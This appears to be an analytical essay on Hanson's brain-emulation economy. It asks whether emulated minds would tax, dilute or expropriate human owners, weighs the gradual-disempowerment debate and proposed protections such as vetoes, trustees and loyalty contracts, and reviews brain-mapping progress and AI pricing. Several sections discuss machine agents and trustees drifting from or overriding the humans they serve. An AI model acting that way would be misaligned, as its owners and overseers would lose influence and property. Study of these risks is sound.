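History gives some reason to expect low taxes in a peaceful em city. In his post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson notes that big rises in top tax rates over the past two centuries mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15% to 67% in 1917. Once such wars are accounted for, increases in top rates did not correlate with a country's wealth, its democracy or the ideology of its ruling party.

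Hanson also expects little redistribution between clans, because em wages would be similar. But typical ems would have less money than the poorest humans, so a redistribution system that treated humans and ems alike would move money from humans to ems. Officials might allow for the higher cost of keeping a human alive, but Hanson warns that they might then encourage or even require humans who needed aid to become ems.

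The government of an em city could tax human investors with the consent of only its own voters. Unless a treaty sets a lower rate, the United States already withholds 30% of most dividends paid to foreigners, who can't vote there. Em savers would probably resist a heavy tax on all shareholders, but they would have less reason to resist one that applied only to biological owners. Humans could threaten to move their money to another city, but that threat would go from serious to weak as their share of the economy fell from a majority to 8%.

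Inflation could wipe out what humans are owed without a vote. A reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers suggested that hyperinflation could destroy all the wealth from before the ems. As in Germany in the 1920s, though, it would ruin lenders but spare people who owned shares and land. Ems might cause it without meaning any harm. Many central banks today aim for inflation of 2% a year, and if an em central bank aimed for 2% per subjective year, prices would rise fivefold every calendar month. Ems would hardly notice, since their interest rates and wages would adjust. Human lenders could protect themselves by linking their loans to prices before the change.

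### Company, inheritance and land law

Reasonable updates to the law could cost human owners a great deal. When a British company issues new shares for cash, it must normally offer them to existing shareholders first and leave the offer open for at least 14 days. Em directors could fairly complain that this is 38 subjective years. If lawmakers changed the period to 14 subjective days, the offer could close after 20 minutes, and humans who slept through it would end up owning a smaller part of the company. American states take custody of many accounts whose owners have been out of touch for three to five years. If those years also became subjective, a state could take custody of an account after about 26 hours.

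Such changes would need the approval of lawmakers where the company is registered, but a company can move its registration. Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas. At 10% leakage per doubling, humans would hold most of the votes for about seven months and could block such a move during that time. But they would have to vote, and individual American investors cast only about 30% of the votes their shares give them.

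Inheritance law matters less because the em era is so short. Fewer than 1% of humans die in a year, so even a complete ban on inheritance would transfer little wealth before the era ended. The danger would grow if the ban stayed in force after that.

Land and energy laws depend on who governs the territory. Hanson thinks ems could easily buy the rest of the Earth but wouldn't care enough to, beyond securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. Human governments could keep control of zoning and power supplies in their own countries, but would have more trouble with anything that crosses borders. In another comment on Hanson's reply to Chalmers, 100 trillion AIs vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They subsidise oxygen for everyone alive at the time who needs it, but anyone born later pays the market price. This is far-fetched,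 but such a law could compensate existing owners fairly and still leave them unable to afford children.

### The case against idle owners

Many ems might support laws like these out of a sense of fairness. In the contract lawyer example, each human-speed copy pays $400 a year for its computer and has $100 left over. If a trillion such copies each paid that $400 to human lenders, the eight billion humans would live on an average of $50,000 a year each, paid by 125 workers per human, most of whom had almost nothing.

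This case also undermines the tax on copies that Hanson suggested as compensation for humans. In a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson conceded that, if each copy is counted separately, it would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich". Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, regardless of how many there were of each or what they were made of. He was worried about a small elite above unemployed humans and exploited uploads. But in the economy Hanson forecasts, applying Hughes's principle would mean taking money from nearly every human with a decent pension.

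Hanson kept asking Hughes whom he counted as poor. Individual copies have the lowest incomes, but a clan with billions of members is very rich as a group. Humans have higher incomes but also need far more to stay alive. In Hanson's view, the poorest might be the ems whom a law prevented from ever existing. Hughes found the question troubling but didn't think he had to settle it before favouring a roughly equal society. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people and giving less weight to the high living costs of humans who refused to become ems, which would give the ems the better claim.

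Human owners could reply that their savings paid for the computers, and that each copy remembers agreeing to the loan, unlike someone born into a family debt. They could add that an em needn't be hungry or ill on its small income. An em politician could answer that a trillion workers had to keep agreements made by perhaps a thousand scanned people.

Doubts about em consciousness would help human owners at first. Caplan wrote in his exchange with Hanson that it makes sense to put the interests of ems ahead of those of biological humans only if ems are literally conscious. If they aren't, nobody is being exploited, and a human legislature that shared Caplan's doubts could deny ems votes without believing it had wronged anyone. But ems would act like people who believed they were conscious, whether or not they were. Once they made the laws, they would be unlikely to accept the doubt as a reason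 to keep paying human owners, and they might resent having heard it for so long.

### Governments that no longer need humans

Kulveit and colleagues, writing about AI in general, describe how people could lose influence without anyone intending it. People steer the economy and government deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because firms and governments need them. Most firms depend on people as workers and customers, and consumer spending is about 70% of American output. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run public offices. If machines took over all these roles, officials would have much less reason to educate people or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil money and can more easily ignore their citizens.

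Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend but would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans are comfortable but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson's forecast for humans closely resembles relative disempowerment.

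Tom Davidson wasn't convinced by the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he replied that some humans would still own the capital and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push their wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He saw no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital themselves, since an owner can let an AI act freely and still keep the profits. Davidson worried more about power passing to a few humans, or about AI systems that don't pursue their owners' goals. He guessed that a future in which every human loses power even though AI does what it should is a tenth as likely as either danger. He also expected people to have time to respond to a gradual problem.

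Davidson's point about subsistence wages applies well to ems, but the rest of his reassurance applies less well because an ordinary em is a person with its own plans and might want to save for retirement. Humans would also have little time to respond if their share of ownership could fall below half within seven months, since many parliaments take longer than that to pass a tax reform.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism, that such scenarios contain too little conflict. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each setback leads to further setbacks, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and push back, and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. This matters for ems because human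 strikes and votes would be far more effective before ems arrived than afterwards. The backlash could produce good protections for owners, a ban on ems, or a law that treated ems so badly that they would have strong reason to repeal it later.

Kulveit and colleagues also fear that machines could develop a culture that humans can't understand, or spread ideas that no human society could survive. This argument is weaker for ems, because they would start with human values and, at least at first, would enjoy human stories and remember human parents. Ems could also step into existing jobs and public offices, so Hanson thinks today's institutions are more likely to survive the arrival of ems than that of less humanlike robots.

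But the argument about need applies fully to biological humans. An em city would need em engineers, taxpayers and police, but it would have no practical use for a retired teacher in Ohio, even if half its officials had grown up there. Human values could do very well in such a city while biological humans lost nearly all their influence over it.

### Constitutions, vetoes and trustees

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of their paper, agrees and considers all the known options horrible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other measures, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Applied to ems, this would keep human owners' share high, but ems would then have no property of their own to lose if they overturned the system.

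A constitution could instead forbid any tax or company rule that treated biological owners worse than em owners. Em savers would then share the cost of a bad law and have reason to oppose it. Hanson includes constitutions among the things that tend to last, but national constitutions since 1789 have lasted only about 19 years on average. If their lifespan depends on subjective time, that is about one calendar week for ems running at 1,000 times human speed. Lawmakers could also delay any change affecting human property by a full calendar year. The delay would probably outlast the careers of everyone who proposed a change, and ems could accept it if it applied to little else. They would be more likely to ignore a constitution that made them wait 1,000 subjective years to fix their own problems.

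Humans could also keep a veto. Hughes suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing "personalities" and the other "bodies". In the first, all of a clan's copies would presumably count as one, so humans would have nearly all the votes. But a chamber that protects a rich minority can lose its power, as Britain's House of Lords did. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later it lost its power to block such budgets, after the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords who would vote with it. Nobody could produce billions of biological voters that quickly. An em majority could still abolish the chamber, or move its business to a city without one, so humans would probably keep their veto longest if they rarely used it.

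Owners could try to keep up by having themselves scanned. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people faithfully and cope with the pace of competition. An em of the owner seems close to ideal for this role, because it would understand what the owner wanted without long instructions. Running a full-time trustee at 1,000 times human speed would cost $1 million a year at the worked example's rates. A million small savers could share one for a dollar a year each, but it would be a copy of only one of them.

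Early scans would destroy the brain, so an owner who wanted an em of themselves as trustee would have to wait for better scanners or rely on a scanned relative. After one calendar month, the trustee would have lived 83 years among other ems, and might care more about them than about the slow human it came from. The owner could regularly replace it with a fresh copy from the original scan, but the new copy would lack what the old one had learned. Even a fresh copy might not be safe, because it would remember earning and saving the money and could sincerely believe that the money was its own.

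Hanson's preferred protection, contracts that pay younger generations for their loyalty, could be affordable. If human owners gave 0.5% of their wealth to each of 33 em generations in a year, they would spend about 15% of it, while the economy grew 4,000-fold. It might be best to put the money into em pensions that hold the same shares as humans, so that diluting human shareholders would also cut em pensions. Paying at retirement would give each generation a reason to behave well throughout its career.

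The contracts would still depend on em courts, and on each generation of ems expecting the next to keep the bargain. That expectation would weaken if ems foresaw that cheaper minds were about to replace them. Humans could improve their chances by starting the payments while their own courts still had authority and ems were still few, so that later generations had pensions that depended on the arrangement from the start.

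## What today's brain research and AI industry show

Human owners do not need contracts with emulations yet. The largest nervous system with a complete wiring map is that of a male fruit fly, whose brain and nerve cord together hold about 166,700 nerve cells. An international team published the map in September 2026, as UKRI announced in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. To make such a map, scientists slice and photograph the tissue, software traces the cells through the images, and people correct the software's mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far this work had progressed in five animals.

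| Animal | Nerve cells | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Ten whole nervous systems |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections unfinished in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, with 104 cells fully corrected |

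### Simulated flies

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two cells but leaves out much of what a working model needs, including the exact strength and delay of those connections and the electrical properties of the cells. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu built a model fly brain without these measurements by giving every cell the same properties and tuning a single number for the strength of all connections. When the team switched on the cells that taste sugar, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies. But most of the virtual brain was silent, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

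In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories. After the male fly's wiring map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault looked for the code behind these videos and found that most of the demonstrations didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. In some, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring produced the behavior.

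Videos of lifelike movement in simulated animals are weak evidence that anyone has captured how a brain works. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though roundworms have no legs.

Scientists also can't yet record the brain activity they would need to fix these models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, but they are usually too slow to catch single signals. Janelia, the American research centre that helped to map the fly, is now moving towards a tiny transparent fish called *Danionella* to watch a whole brain at work. NPR's *Is a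 transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the number of Janelia scientists working on the fish may rise from about 10 to 100 or more.

Learning is harder still, because scientists would have to watch the same connections repeatedly to find the rules by which they change over hours and days. The microscopes that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so most models keep the connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, estimates that such a model of a person might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The contract lawyer's copies would be no use to a client if they forgot the start of the meeting, and even the briefest spurs in Hanson's forecast work for about an hour.

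A model with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, according to the same post. Hanson had already observed in *Chace on Age of Em* that people on recreational drugs are very good emulations of sober people, yet are worth much less in most jobs. He dates the start of the em era to when ems become cheaper than humans for most jobs, which could be long after the first scan.

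### The price of a brain

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the remaining cost of a mouse map was paying people to correct errors, and Google's PATHFINDER software has cut that work by a factor of about 80. Other researchers give each neuron its own colour code so software can follow it more easily.

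| Project | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse wiring map, as seen in 2023 | $7 billion to $21 billion | Wellcome Trust |
| First mouse wiring map, as seen now | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Schons |
| First human wiring map | About $100 billion | Schons |
| First convincing mouse emulation, in the 2030s | About $1 billion | Schons |
| First human emulation, by the late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Schons |

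The estimates vary widely. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, think a mouse map could soon cost nearer $30 million, but they are arguing for funding the project. Schons calls the two emulation figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50. The cost given for the human map is the mouse's multiplied by 1,000. That may be too pessimistic, since the 2026 post estimates that the microscopes for a human scan would cost about $4 billion if engineers combined the best existing methods. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, still considers a human map a distant goal.

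Hanson's economy needs emulations that are cheap to run as well as possible to make. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 processors, with connections partly guessed from a brain scan of one of the researchers. The model ran at 1/120 of human speed. The 2026 post estimates that a more realistic emulation could run at up to about five times human speed but would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. The post's writer made these rough calculations with help from Claude, an AI model.

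If these estimates are roughly right, today's hardware falls far short of what an em economy would need. Running one em for a year would cost $350 million, compared with $1,000 in the contract lawyer example. At five times human speed, an hour of the em's work would cost $8,000, or 40 times what a senior professional charges. If the cost of computing halved every two years, as in Hanson's 2001 model, the em would become cheaper than that professional in 11 to 15 years, depending on its speed, and would cost $1,000 a year after 37 years. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 such ems, whereas Hanson forecasts trillions.

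Better engineering could greatly shorten this wait. The post cites an estimate that a computer could do the brain's useful work with 300 to 1,000 times less computing than emulating the brain requires. If costs fell in proportion, an hour of emulation would cost between $40 and $130. Nobody knows whether an emulation simplified that much would keep behaving like the original person for long, and it might still need a lot of memory.

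### AI came first

One reason Hanson expected emulations before other human-level machines was the slow pace of AI research. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, whereas he expected the technologies for emulation to be ready within about a century.

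Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations arrived. AI has already passed that point, while the best emulation so far is of a fly and can't remember anything. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions about future events. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's main developments, but also AI's continuing trouble running a business.

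Emulation may even depend on very capable AI being developed first. The 2026 post suggests that such AI could make a human emulation possible after roughly a year of work. Growing neurons and learning their rules would take 3 to 12 months, tests on mice another 2 to 4, and the human scan 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in order, because a scan destroys the brain and engineers would want to be sure beforehand that they were collecting the right information. By then AI would already do the work that ems were supposed to do, at a small fraction of the cost, so on this timetable there would be no em era.

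Hanson has become less specific about emulations than he was in 2016. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to an argument he made in 2023, quotes him as expecting AI to drive the next era of faster growth, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations". The reply objects that past jumps in growth are weak evidence about the next one unless we can explain what caused them. This is also a fair criticism of the monthly doubling time in his book, which rests partly on the same trend.

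Hanson's older argument in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* allows for AI arriving early. He considers it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent AI that can do everything. If AI takes over jobs gradually, some should remain for ems, and he thinks his scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if they earned only 10% of world income. That may be true of how ems would live and organise themselves, but a 10% share would help human owners much less, because their retirement would depend mainly on the other 90%. Ems would also have to be the cheapest workers for at least some jobs, and at $8,000 an hour those would have to be jobs that only a particular person's mind could do.

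If other AI arrives before brain emulations, the prediction that humans would live on their investments holds up better than the prediction of an em era. Hanson's 2001 model covered any machine that could replace a worker, and in 2016 he expected humans in a world of ordinary robots to live on their assets too.

### Does AI sell for what it costs to run?

AI systems allow a partial test of the wage argument because a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can afford. If Hanson is right about copying, the price of a model's work should depend on the cost of those computers, not on what a human would charge for the same job.

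The comparison with human pay supports him. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Leading models cost $10 to $30 per million tokens produced, according to the 2026 post, so a 2,000-word memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. A professional who spent three hours on it at $200 an hour would charge $600. The AI's memo may need checking, and a model that reasons at length or writes several drafts uses many more tokens, but even a hundred times as many would cost only $3 to $9.

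The price of work of a given quality has also fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that did about as well on many tests. Competition is part of the reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and charged $2.19 per million tokens for it, compared with $60 for o1. The leading companies' models are still close in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted in November that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level on one index of ability and three points apart on another.

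Even so, prices have not fallen all the way to running cost. The 2026 post assumes that one copy of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips, each rented for $2 an hour. With 16 chips and the lowest price, the company would cover its rent of $32 an hour by selling 3.2 million tokens an hour. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 53 million tokens an hour. Many leading models are slower than DeepSeek's, but one ten times slower would still cover its rent if customers kept it busy.

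DeepSeek also published a direct comparison of its computing cost and potential revenue, which few AI companies do. Its computing cost about $87,000 a day, and it would have earned $562,000 a day if it had charged R1's full price for every token. That is about 6.5 times the cost, compared with the factor of four that Hanson allows for em wages. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek provided a lot of its service for free, offered discounts at night and charged less for another model. These figures are nearly two years old and describe one unusually efficient company, so they don't show how large the gap is today.

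Hanson's theory predicts some gap between price and running costs, because the price of work also has to cover training. Training added only $11 to the wage of each of the lawyer's copies, who could use it for years. A leading AI model is very expensive to train and may be replaced by a better one within months, so the price of each token has to cover more of the training cost. An AI company can therefore charge several times its running costs and still lose money.

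Part of the cost of running AI is profit for chip suppliers. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales in its 2025 financial year after paying to make its products. This resembles Peter St Onge's case, in which scarce computers enrich their owners. So far, AI fits the claim that copying separates the price of work from human pay better than it fits the idea that the price falls to the bare cost of making and powering the machine.

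The test covers only the supply of workers. An AI model can't turn down a low wage, so the test doesn't show how little a capable em would accept. Human wages also haven't fallen with the price of tokens, and Hanson's model doesn't predict that they would until machines can do nearly every job.

### What a saver can own

If Nvidia collects much of the money, Hanson's old advice to buy a broad fund has worked quite well. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in late 2025. Its founder, Jensen Huang, owned less than 4% of the company, and funds and other investors held most of the rest. Anyone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund owned about $800 of Nvidia without needing to predict that chips for computer games would be useful for AI. The fund also owned Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which rent out computing and have invested in AI companies.

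The companies that make the leading models were much harder to buy. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and staff and other investors 47%. Microsoft was then about 6.5% of the S&P 500, and its OpenAI stake was worth a little over 3% of Microsoft's value, so the saver with $10,000 in the fund owned about $20 of OpenAI.

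Savers also held a little of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, through shares in Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet owned about 14% of the company in early 2025, and Amazon was another large investor. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Those who tripled their money in those six months were mostly founders, staff, venture funds and large companies.

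This changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public. Funds that track the whole American market usually buy a large new company within weeks, while companies have traditionally had to wait a year to join the S&P 500. Most index providers count only freely traded shares, so funds tend to start with a small stake in a company whose insiders hold most of the stock. A listed company must also publish its accounts regularly, which should make it easier to compare Anthropic's prices with its costs.

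The delay would matter far more in an em economy. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took more than five years to reach public investors, while Hanson's whole em era lasts only one or two years. An em company could mature much faster, since five subjective years would pass in two days. But if index rules still required a wait of one calendar year and the economy doubled monthly, savers would miss 12 doublings. Meanwhile, they would own shares in the hardware makers and some of the early backers, and would have to hope that enough of the profit went to those companies.

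Owning shares doesn't bring much control even now. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes through special shares that carry ten votes each, so index funds couldn't outvote them even by voting together. Only about 58% of American families owned any shares in 2022, counting retirement accounts, and the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the total by value.

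### Workers without savings or relatives

AI systems are worse evidence about whether ems would leave human property alone. They own nothing, so they can't cause leakage by buying shares from humans, and they have no retirement fund that a seizure would put at risk. They also have no parents or old friends among the human owners. A company owns each model and can delete it, which is closer to what Caplan expects for ems than to what Hanson recommends. If an AI system respects property today, that may reflect its training and the company's controls, which might not apply to ems with legal rights.

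AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can sound like people who respect property, but that doesn't mean they respect it themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would remember the event or know that it had forgotten. A model could likewise describe gratitude towards human parents without having any.

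The first emulations might not have such memories either. Schons expects that engineers won't be able to collect enough data from one brain and will combine data from many, so the first human emulations will be generic rather than copies of a particular person. Such ems might think much as people do but have no family among the humans whose shares they managed.
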